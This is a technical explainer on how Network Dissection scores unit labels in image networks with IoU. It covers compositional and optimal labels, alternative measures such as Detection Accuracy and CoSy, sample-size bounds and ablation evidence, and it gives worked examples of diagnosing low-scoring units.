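The test did not exclude units with an IoU below 0.04. The group chose the 194 units by human judgement alone, and the six categories add up to 194. If only 99 units pass the cutoff, as in the AlexNet on the project's results page, raters accepted at least 39 labels that scored below the cutoff, which is at least 41% of the low-scoring labels they judged.

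That doesn't make the cutoff too strict, because raters saw only each unit's top images and could accept a label that was too broad.

### Crosswalks and windows

Zhou and colleagues show two units in the fourth convolutional layer that people and Network Dissection named differently. People described one by a pattern, "horizontal lines", and Network Dissection labeled it "crosswalk". People described the other by an object, "windows", and Network Dissection labeled it with a texture, "chequered".

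Both names can fit the top images, because a crosswalk has parallel lines and the windows of an office block form a chequered pattern. The IoU doesn't determine which name is correct either. Suppose a unit responds to all horizontal lines, is active on 0.5% of the pixels, and covers 60% of the crosswalk pixels. If crosswalks fill 0.1% of the pixels, the overlap is 0.06% and the union is 0.54%, so "crosswalk" scores 0.11, well above the cutoff, even though 88% of the active region is on blinds, stairs, shelves and other things with horizontal lines.

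### Four kinds of mismatch

A label can fail to match what a unit responds to in at least four ways.

- **The vocabulary has no word for the concept.** Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example. Suppose a unit fires on every corner, half of its active region is on walls, and walls fill 10% of the pixels. With an active share of 0.5%, "wall" scores 0.024, however reliably the unit finds corners.
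- **The concept is narrower than any label.** Zhou and colleagues mention a unit that detects the leg of a wooden stool. If such legs make up 2% of all chair pixels, a unit that marks them perfectly scores 0.02 on "chair", with a precision of 100%.
- **The concept is broader than the label.** One GoogLeNet unit that Zhou and colleagues show responds to both horses and dogs. With either animal as its label, the other counts as an error.
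- **The unit is polysemantic.** Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe a ResNet-18 unit that responds to bookcases and fire stations. Its best single label is "bookcase", with an IoU of 0.063.

The score does not distinguish a broad unit from a polysemantic one. If a unit's active region covers all horses and dogs, in equal areas, and nothing else, "dog" scores 0.50, and "bookcase" scores the same for a unit that responds this way to bookcases and fire stations. With n concepts of equal area, each scores 1/n, so a perfect detector of 26 kinds of furniture would score below the cutoff on every kind if the vocabulary had no word for furniture.

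Whether a unit responds to several concepts or to one is also partly a matter of judgement. Another unit in the same GoogLeNet layer responds to jets and white ellipsoids. Listing these separately makes the unit look polysemantic, but the body of a jet is roughly a white ellipsoid, so the unit may respond to that shape.

### Labels built from several concepts

Mu and Andreas tried to solve this problem with compositional labels, which join concepts with OR, AND and NOT. The mask for "water OR river" contains every pixel with either label, "bed AND bedroom" contains only pixels with both, and "water AND NOT blue" contains the water pixels that are not blue. They then compute the IoU as they would for a single concept.

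There are too many combinations of concepts to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates at each step.

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept in the vocabulary, using each operator, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best labels and repeat step 2 until they reach the maximum length.

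Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They used the ADE20K part of Broden, which has 1,105 concepts, and the usual 0.5% threshold. The mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and further concepts added little.

Unit 106 evidently responds to sports fields in general, though its best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The score rises to 0.12 with a three-concept label and 0.17 with a ten-concept label. The ten-concept label includes pitches, baseball fields, and volleyball, tennis and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings.

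Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand, along with each unit's ten-concept label. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic. The 88 meaningful units were of three types.

- For 50 units, the concepts were related in meaning, such as different kinds of tower.
- For 28 units, the concepts looked alike but were unrelated in meaning. One label was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas interpret as vertical rails, a pattern that Broden has no label for.
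- For 10 units, the label was a narrower version of a concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

If the sample is representative, a unit more often matches a single concept poorly because the vocabulary is limited than because the unit has several unrelated functions. However, two people made these judgements, and someone looking for a common theme can find one in many lists of ten concepts.

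### Why a longer label scores higher

Raising the maximum label length should never lower the best score, because a search that allows ten concepts can still return a label with only one. Part of the rise in the mean IoU therefore comes from the method itself. Mu and Andreas also scored the labels on the same images they used to choose them.

A simple condition shows when another concept helps. Let s be the current IoU, and let a be the fraction of the newly added pixels that are active. Adding the concept with OR raises the score if

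a > s / (1 + s).

At an IoU of 0.059, only 5.6% of the new pixels have to be active for the score to rise. The expected figure for an unrelated concept is 0.5%, so most irrelevant concepts still lower the score. But a scene that appears in only ten images can reach 5.6% by chance if the unit fires strongly in one or two of them.

Such accidents probably explain only a small part of the increase. Suppose the active region and the label each have 10,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.060. On the same scale, a scene with ten images in ADE20K has about 900 pixels. If 72 of these (8%) are active, adding the scene to the label raises the IoU to 0.061. Nine such accidents would raise it to 0.068, a gain of 0.008, whereas the mean IoU in the experiment rose by 0.040. Choosing each label on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would show how much of the gain is not due to chance.

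The condition is reversed for AND NOT, so excluding a concept raises the score if less than 5.6% of the removed pixels are active. This can improve a label without changing its meaning. Unit 3 scores 0.094 with "auditorium" and 0.230 with a ten-concept label that excludes ceilings and floors. Mu and Andreas describe the unit as detecting screens. Removing the ceiling and floor brings the whole-image mask closer to the part of the auditorium where the unit is active.

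A real gain in IoU doesn't prove that a label is coherent, either. Mu and Andreas's appendix lists units in numerical order, without selecting good examples. Of 29 units among the first 31, they describe ten as polysemantic and 19 as meaningful. When the label grows from one concept to three, the mean IoU rises from 0.047 to 0.070 in the polysemantic group and from 0.062 to 0.093 in the meaningful group, an increase of 49% in both. A large gain therefore indicates that the unit responds to more than its single label, but not whether the added concepts belong together.

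In the same list, longer labels make the 0.04 cutoff much easier to pass. Nine of the first 31 units score below 0.04 with one concept, and all nine pass with three-concept labels. Four of the nine are polysemantic and five are meaningful, so a single-concept score below 0.04 is not good evidence that a unit is polysemantic.

Longer labels also make units look more specialised. With one concept per label, only 42% of the labels belong to a single unit, and 15 units share "pool table". That figure rises to 97% with three concepts. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of specialisation, but two units with similar behaviour could easily end up with different labels, because there are about 12 billion ways to write a label with three of the 1,105 concepts, though many are equivalent.

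### Evidence that does not depend on the overlap

Mu and Andreas also used the labels to predict how editing an image would change the network's output. The unit labeled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they turned the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". Another unit, which contributes to the prediction "clean room", responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room".

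These results support parts of the labels that might otherwise look like noise, such as the exclusion of blue. But they are a few chosen examples, and an edit can affect many units. The blue water also changed the predictions of several other networks, which have different units. Mu and Andreas attribute this to a bias in the training data that all the networks had learned. The igloo affected only the ResNet-18, so it is better evidence about that network.

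"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" also compared each unit's IoU with the network's accuracy on inputs that activated the unit. For the ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.31 and grew with the length of the labels, which suggests that longer labels capture something relevant to the task. But in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The units that best matched a short label responded to superficial cues, such as the word "nobody", which often led the model to a wrong answer. A high IoU can therefore show that a label describes a unit well, but not that the unit is useful.

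### Comparing labels of different lengths

Because IoU favours longer labels, Makinwa and colleagues also used Detection Accuracy to compare Network Dissection's single concepts with three-concept labels. Detection Accuracy is the share of images containing a concept in which the unit marks any part of that concept.

| Network | Units | Three-concept label has higher IoU | Three-concept label has higher Detection Accuracy |
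|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 43.2% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 45.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 42.8% |

The longer label has a higher IoU for all but one of the 512 units in the ResNet-18. Its Detection Accuracy is higher for 221 units and lower for 289, with two ties. So for more than half of the units, the longer label fits the pixels better but includes more images in which the unit doesn't respond to what the label describes.

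The single concept may still be the wrong label for those 289 units, because Detection Accuracy is also biased. Suppose a unit responds to 60 of 100 images with pitches and 20 of 100 other images with tennis courts. Detection Accuracy is 60% for "pitch" but 80/200, or 40%, for "pitch OR tennis court". If two concepts never share an image, joining them with OR gives a value between their separate values. An accurate label for a unit that detects both concepts therefore scores lower than a label that names only the concept it detects more reliably.

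Makinwa and colleagues found this problem when they used Detection Accuracy to choose among the ten or so best labels at each step. About 85.5% of the ResNet-18 units got a single-concept label. The correlation between Detection Accuracy and the network's classification accuracy was 0.36 with labels chosen this way, down from 0.49 with ordinary three-concept labels.

They had more success using IoU to choose the concepts and Detection Accuracy only to decide when to stop adding them. The correlation rose to 0.53, and the labels varied in length from unit to unit. The search stopped at one concept for 245 units. On inspection, that concept summed up the longer label for 179 of them. For the other 66, the search had stopped only because more concepts did not raise Detection Accuracy. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that adding concepts can inflate IoU and recommend reporting several measures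 together.

### Labels with a guaranteed highest score

Even the longer labels may not be the best available, because beam search can discard the beginning of a good label. For ResNet-18 unit 56, for example, the best label of up to three concepts is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051, but beam search returns "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045. "Table OR chair" covers furniture in every kind of room, so it presumably scores too low for beam search to keep it in the early steps.

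In November 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin published the first method guaranteed to find the highest-scoring label. For each unfinished label, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the score that any extension of it could reach. It discards the label if this limit is below a score that another label is certain to reach.

For example, suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, and an unfinished label covers 20 of them and 200 inactive pixels. If one more concept can add at most 15 active pixels, extending the label with OR cannot raise the IoU above 35/300, or about 0.12. If another label is certain to score 0.13, the algorithm can skip all OR extensions of the unfinished label without checking them.

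The limits are easiest to calculate for pixels with only one annotation, since two concepts can't overlap there. Where pixels have several annotations, a range of overlaps is possible, which makes the search slower. On Broden, where such pixels are common, the algorithm took about 96 minutes per ResNet-18 unit. An ordinary beam search that kept five candidates took about 99 minutes, and La Rosa and Gilpin's faster version of beam search took two minutes.

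The table shows how often beam search missed the best label on Broden. The scores are averages over the units that the two methods labelled differently.

| Network | Beam search label not optimal | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search does not explain the low scores. Optimal labels raise the mean IoU over all units in the ResNet-18 layer by less than 0.001. In the DenseNet-161, the mean IoU of the affected units is barely above 0.04 even with optimal labels.

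The labels changed more than the scores did. The optimal label contained different concepts in 76% of the ResNet-18 cases, 93% of the AlexNet cases and 73% of the DenseNet-161 cases. Overall, beam search chose at least one wrong concept, judged against the label with the highest IoU, for about 7% of ResNet-18 units, 21% of AlexNet units and 28% of DenseNet-161 units.

In other cases, beam search and the optimal method returned the same concepts but combined them differently. One beam search label was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no images of them. The optimal method returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score but excludes only flowers in dining rooms, which the images can test.

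"Optimal" means only that no other label of up to three concepts from this vocabulary has a higher IoU. The optimal label can be harder to interpret than the one beam search finds. For ResNet-18 unit 39, beam search returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.044, which suggests that the unit detects bedding. The optimal label is "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", with an IoU of 0.047. It corrects a misleading impression if the unit responds to all three, but if the unit responds to smooth, flat surfaces, neither label describes that.

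Two labels can also have nearly the same score. For unit 70, "(bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit" scores 0.0611 and "bed OR ball pit OR pillow" scores 0.0610. A few changed annotations could reverse their order. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest returning all labels within a chosen distance of the best score, although a long list is harder to interpret.

A different method can give yet another label. CLIP-Dissect (2023) reduces a unit's response to one number per image and picks the concept that correlates best with these numbers. For unit 56, La Rosa and Gilpin report that it chose the scene "inn", with "hunting lodge" and "hotel breakfast area" also in its top three. These labels are compatible with tables and chairs in dining rooms. They describe the kind of image that activates the unit, while the compositional label describes where in the image the unit fires.

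La Rosa and Gilpin advise against searching for the optimal label for units whose best label scores below 0.04. Many combinations of concepts have similar scores for these units, so the algorithm has to examine far more of them, and the best one means little. Such a unit may have no specialised function at its highest activations, or it may respond to something that no combination of three concepts from the vocabulary can express.

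## How to find out what a particular low score means

Units that behave very differently can all have an IoU of 0.05, which is just above the cutoff. For example, three hypothetical units could each be active on 0.5% of the pixels and score 0.05 with their best label. The first unit's best label is wall, which fills 10% of the pixels, the second's is car, which fills 3%, and the third's is lamp, which fills 0.5%.

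| | Wall unit | Car unit | Lamp unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept share | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 100% | 33% | 9.5% |
| Recall | 5% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Score ceiling | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Precision compared with chance | 10 times | 11 times | 19 times |

For a score of 0.05, precision can be calculated from the two shares: p = (0.05 / 1.05) × (1 + f/q). A researcher who knows how much of the dataset a concept fills can therefore calculate the values in this table without rerunning the network.

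### The wall unit

Every active pixel is on a wall, so this is the highest "wall" score possible for a unit that is active on this share of pixels. The low score is therefore not evidence against the label, but it doesn't show whether the unit responds to walls in general or only to some of them.

Network Dissection has already scored the unit against the narrower labels in its vocabulary. If more than 14% of the active region were on a concept that fills 1% of the pixels, that concept would have scored above 0.05 and replaced "wall" as the unit's label. So if the unit prefers one kind of wall, it is probably a kind that the vocabulary doesn't name.

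The next check is to lower the activation threshold and measure what share of the newly active pixels are on walls. If the active share grows from 0.5% to 2% of pixels and nearly all the new ones are on walls, the unit responds to walls even at activations well below its peak. If only about 10% of them are, which is the rate for pixels picked at random, the label describes only the strongest activations. The change in IoU is a poor guide here. At a score of 0.05, the IoU rises whenever more than 4.8% of the added pixels are on walls, so it would rise even if the unit's weaker activations were pure noise.

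### The car unit

Two-thirds of this unit's active region is outside the car masks. Those pixels could be unlabeled cars, buses, road, or spillover past a car's edge caused by the coarse grid, and the score would be the same in each case. The next check is to look at what the images show in that part of the region.

Suppose a researcher inspects 100 active positions outside the masks and finds 20 on cars that the annotators missed, 25 just beyond the edge of a labeled car, 40 on buses and trucks, and 15 on unrelated things. Counting the missed cars as correct raises precision from 33% to 47%. Extending the label to "car OR bus OR truck" raises it further, to 73%. But if buses and trucks fill 1% of the pixels, the IoU rises only from 0.05 to 0.09 at most, so the score is still low even though the new label is a good description of the unit.

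### The lamp unit

The lamp unit has the weakest label of the three, although its precision is furthest above chance. About 90% of its active region falls on things other than lamps. A difference in size can't explain the low score, because lamps fill exactly as many pixels as the unit marks.

Missing annotations are an unlikely explanation. If 90% of the region were really on lamps, the annotators would have labeled only about a tenth of the lamp pixels inside it, and checking a few dozen photographs would show that. More likely, the unit responds to a feature that lamps share with other objects, such as a bright round shape, or to several unrelated things.

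A tighter threshold helps to narrow this down. Suppose that at an active share of 0.1%, 40% of the active region is on lamps. The IoU is then 0.07, and lamps are among the things that excite the unit most. If precision instead stays at 9.5%, the IoU falls to 0.016, and lamps do not stand out even where the unit is most active. The best label is then whatever the other 90% of the region has in common, if anything.

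### The order of the checks

1. **Inspect active pixels outside the mask.** Draw about 100 positions at random from the whole active region, at most one per photograph, and write down what is there. The top images are no substitute, because they leave out most of the region.
2. **Look for unlabeled instances.** If many of the sampled positions are on the concept after all, correct the masks and recompute the score. The correction has to include instances where the unit was inactive, or it will flatter the unit.
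3. **Sweep the threshold.** Try active shares of, say, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%, and compare the precision of each newly added band with the concept share.
4. **Try related and combined labels.** Start with those that the inspection suggested. Testing five plausible labels leaves much less room for an accidental match than testing every combination of three concepts.
5. **Retest on fresh images.** Fix the label and the threshold first, then score them on images that played no part in choosing either.

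The check for annotation errors comes early because such errors would distort both the sweep and the search for a better label. The retest comes last because it requires unused images, and a researcher who changes the label after seeing the result needs another set.

The wall unit can skip straight to the sweep, since it has no active pixels outside the mask.

### How many images a retest needs

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a measured score can be from the score on an unlimited supply of similar images. They treat a unit as either on or off for each image. For IoU, what counts is the number of images n in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. Images with neither add nothing. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

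√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 such images and δ at 5%, this is 0.043, nearly as large as the three units' score. Keeping the error below 0.01 would take about 18,400 images. If the guarantee has to hold for all 1,197 Broden concepts at once, the error with 1,000 images is 0.073.

These figures are pessimistic because the formula has to hold for any score, and scores near 0 vary less than scores near 0.5. For a true IoU of 0.05 and 1,000 independent images, the ordinary standard error is about 0.007, so a retest of that size can distinguish 0.05 from 0.02 but not from 0.04. In Network Dissection, using the number of images as the sample size is safer than using the number of pixels, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

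Yan and colleagues also propose a check on the label itself. They draw 100 new datasets from the original images, each the original size but with some images repeated and others left out, and run the labeling method on each. They then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If a unit has one dominant label, the set contains only that label. The set for ResNet-18 unit 70, whose two best compositional labels had almost the same score, would probably contain both.

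On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, possibly because it uses the location of each activation. But a stable label can still be wrong. The paper's guarantee applies only if the right concept is in the vocabulary and has the highest true score by some margin. If the lamp unit responds to bright round shapes and the vocabulary has no word for them, "lamp" could get the highest score in all 100 runs. Resampling also repeats the annotation errors in the original images, so it can't replace new images.

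### What the tests of IoU support

IoU might be a bad measure of how well a description fits a unit, which would make the checks above useless. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by comparing 18 such measures. Two of their tests take a correct description and make it worse.

- **The Missing Labels Test** deletes half of the concept's labels at random. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
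- **The Extra Labels Test** adds labels to random images until the concept has twice as many. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

A good measure should fall both times. The researchers required a fall of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units, both in real networks and among simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The tests on real networks covered eight settings and included image classifiers and two language models.

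IoU fell for 93.6% of real units when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra labels. It passed, as did the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy failed because it fell for only 23.8% of units with missing labels and 70.4% with extra ones. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, deleting half its labels lowers a perfect unit's accuracy by only 0.0005 but lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.5.

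The final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes lowers the average for missing labels. IoU fell for only 56.8% of its units, compared with at least 95% in each of the other seven settings. Deleting labels at random lowers IoU on average, but a single deletion can miss the images that activate the unit, and most tests used only one deletion per unit. In another network, IoU fell for 97.2% of units when averaged over 100 deletions, up from 95.4%.

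Precision (which the paper calls recall, swapping the two names) fell for 98.7% of units when labels were missing. It fell for none when there were extra labels, because adding labels can't remove a label that an active image already has.

A measure that passes does react to a worse label, but the reaction may be small. The same changes affect the three invented units very differently.

| Unit | Original IoU | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
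|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| Car | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| Lamp | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

All six changes would count as passes. But for the wall unit, a label that covers a random half of all walls scores almost as well as "wall".

### Units with known concepts

In the same paper's ranking experiment on units with known functions, correlation averaged 0.877 and IoU 0.814, where 1 means that every correct description outranks every wrong one. The difference depends on which wrong descriptions are available. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, IoU reached 0.999 and correlation 1.000 when the only available descriptions were the 1,000 class names. When the researchers added broader categories and units that stand for them, IoU fell to 0.876 and correlation to 0.940. Precision fell from 0.999 to 0.083, because every image of a class also belongs to the broader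 category. Any check that uses only images that activate the unit has the same weakness, including the usual practice of asking people whether a label fits the top images.

There is good evidence for using IoU to rank candidate labels for a unit, but not for reading an IoU of 0.05 as "5% right" or for any particular cutoff. The F1 score, which equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), always puts labels in the same order as IoU and did exactly as well in the ranking experiment. Switching from IoU to F1 therefore raises the scores without changing any labels. For example, an IoU of 0.05 corresponds to an F1 score of 0.095, and an IoU of 0.30 corresponds to 0.46.

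Even the evidence for ranking labels has limits. The researchers tuned the activation threshold, but Network Dissection fixes it in advance, and a fixed threshold can rank a narrow label above a correct broad one. The tests on image networks used labels for whole images, so they don't cover the effects of coarse grids and badly drawn masks. The researchers also warn that final-layer units may differ systematically from hidden ones.

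### Checks that need no masks

Human raters can test a label that has no masks, as long as they see more than the images that activate the unit most. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked raters whether a concept was present in images from across a unit's full activation range, then correlated the answers with the activations.

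Rating every image for one label of one unit would have cost about $600. The researchers instead chose images that were likely to affect the correlation, using a model that matches images with text to guess where the concept appears. They then corrected for the uneven sampling. This method needed about a thirtieth as many ratings as choosing images at random.

Rater errors are a serious problem for rare concepts. On five units with clear concepts, raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of 10,000 images contain a lamp, a single rater with that error rate would correctly report a lamp in about 44 images and wrongly report one in about 1,290. Even a majority of three raters, if their mistakes were independent, would wrongly report a lamp in about 460. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was in each image, which reduced the number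 of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

Text-to-image models offer a check that takes less work. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images from a unit's label and compares the unit's average activation on them with its activation on ordinary photographs. Its main score is the chance that a generated image activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does. For final-layer units in four networks, true labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

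This would be a useful test for the lamp unit. If generated images of lamps don't activate it more than ordinary photographs do, the label is probably wrong. A high score is weaker evidence that the label is right, because labels that are too narrow also score well. A unit that responds to all furniture would respond to generated chairs, so "chair" could score close to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to missing labels, because the method treats the ordinary photographs as if none of them showed the concept. Some labels are also hard to draw, such as "white objects", an example from Kopf and colleagues.

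*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) combines several of these checks. It measures a unit's activation on images generated from its label, tests whether the unit distinguishes them from 500 random photographs, and correlates the unit's activations on held-out images with a model's estimate of how well each image matches the label. Labels were more faithful when the method used contrastive examples as well as images that activate the unit. The gain was clearest for activation on generated images and weaker for the other two measures. For a low-scoring unit, the correlation on held-out images is the most useful addition because it can reveal that a label is too narrow when tests on generated images would not.

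### What the network uses the unit for

All of these checks test what makes a unit respond. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish this from how the unit's activation affects the network's output, and note that an ideal explanation might need a separate description for each.

Under Freiesleben's definition, a part of a network represents a concept only if that part is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing that part removes or alters the concept's role in the prediction.

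In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed units from a VGG-16 trained on scenes by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining the network. For each scene class, they measured how accurately the network could distinguish that class from all the others, where chance is 50%. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced this accuracy on the training images, and used separate images to measure the effect of removing groups of units.

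| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units had labels that make sense for a ski resort: snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over chance. Other classes were similar, with accuracy falling to 53.0% on average when each class's 20 most important units were removed.

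Bau and colleagues also found that units important to more classes tended to have a higher IoU. This suggests that the score is related to how the network works, but it is only a tendency, so the lamp unit could still be vital to one class.

An earlier experiment, reported by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found a partly opposite result by removing single units from an AlexNet trained on scenes. Removing a unit with a higher IoU lowered accuracy more on the class it affected most, but lowered overall accuracy less. This is compatible with the 2020 result, because that study counted the classes for which a unit was among the four most important, not the total accuracy lost. In the 2018 experiment, a unit's selectivity for one class also predicted its largest accuracy loss on any class better than its IoU did.

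### Whether removal satisfies Freiesleben

Freiesleben finds the 2018 results unconvincing. Removing a single unit hardly changes overall accuracy, and he puts the average drop for the affected class at around 8%, with one extreme case of 50%. From this he infers that ResNet would probably recognize airplanes almost as well with all 37 of its airplane units removed.

The first part is a fair objection to the idea that one unit holds one concept. The inference about 37 units is much weaker, because damage grows quickly when several important units are removed. In the same 2018 study, removing the five most informative units for a class reduced accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%. Removing random sets of units made almost no difference. However, both studies chose these groups for the damage that removing them does, not for a shared label,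 so neither tests the airplane example.

An experiment on a GAN comes closer to what Freiesleben asks for. Bau and colleagues took a network that generates pictures of churches and removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree". This reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. Buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls that trees had hidden. The label therefore predicted which object would disappear, but it took 20 units to remove about half of the trees, so this is evidence for the group of units and not for any one of them.

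### Why removal can't confirm a label

Zhou and colleagues describe one AlexNet unit that responds to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms, while overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%. These drops show that the network uses the unit to recognise bedrooms, but one would expect the same drops if the unit detected pillows, or any pale, flat surface at knee height, instead of beds.

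A label can still be correct if removing the unit does no damage. If five units respond to beds, the network may do well enough with four. Similarly, the kitchen GAN can produce windows without its window unit.

Removing a unit's activation is more informative when competing labels imply different results. For the lamp unit, a researcher could set the activation to zero only on lamps in one run, and only at an equal number of equally strong positions elsewhere in another. If the network's predictions change mainly in the first run, the network uses the unit's response to lamps, even though lamps make up a tenth of the active region. If the predictions change by a similar amount in both runs, "lamp" is too narrow a label for what the network uses the unit to detect.
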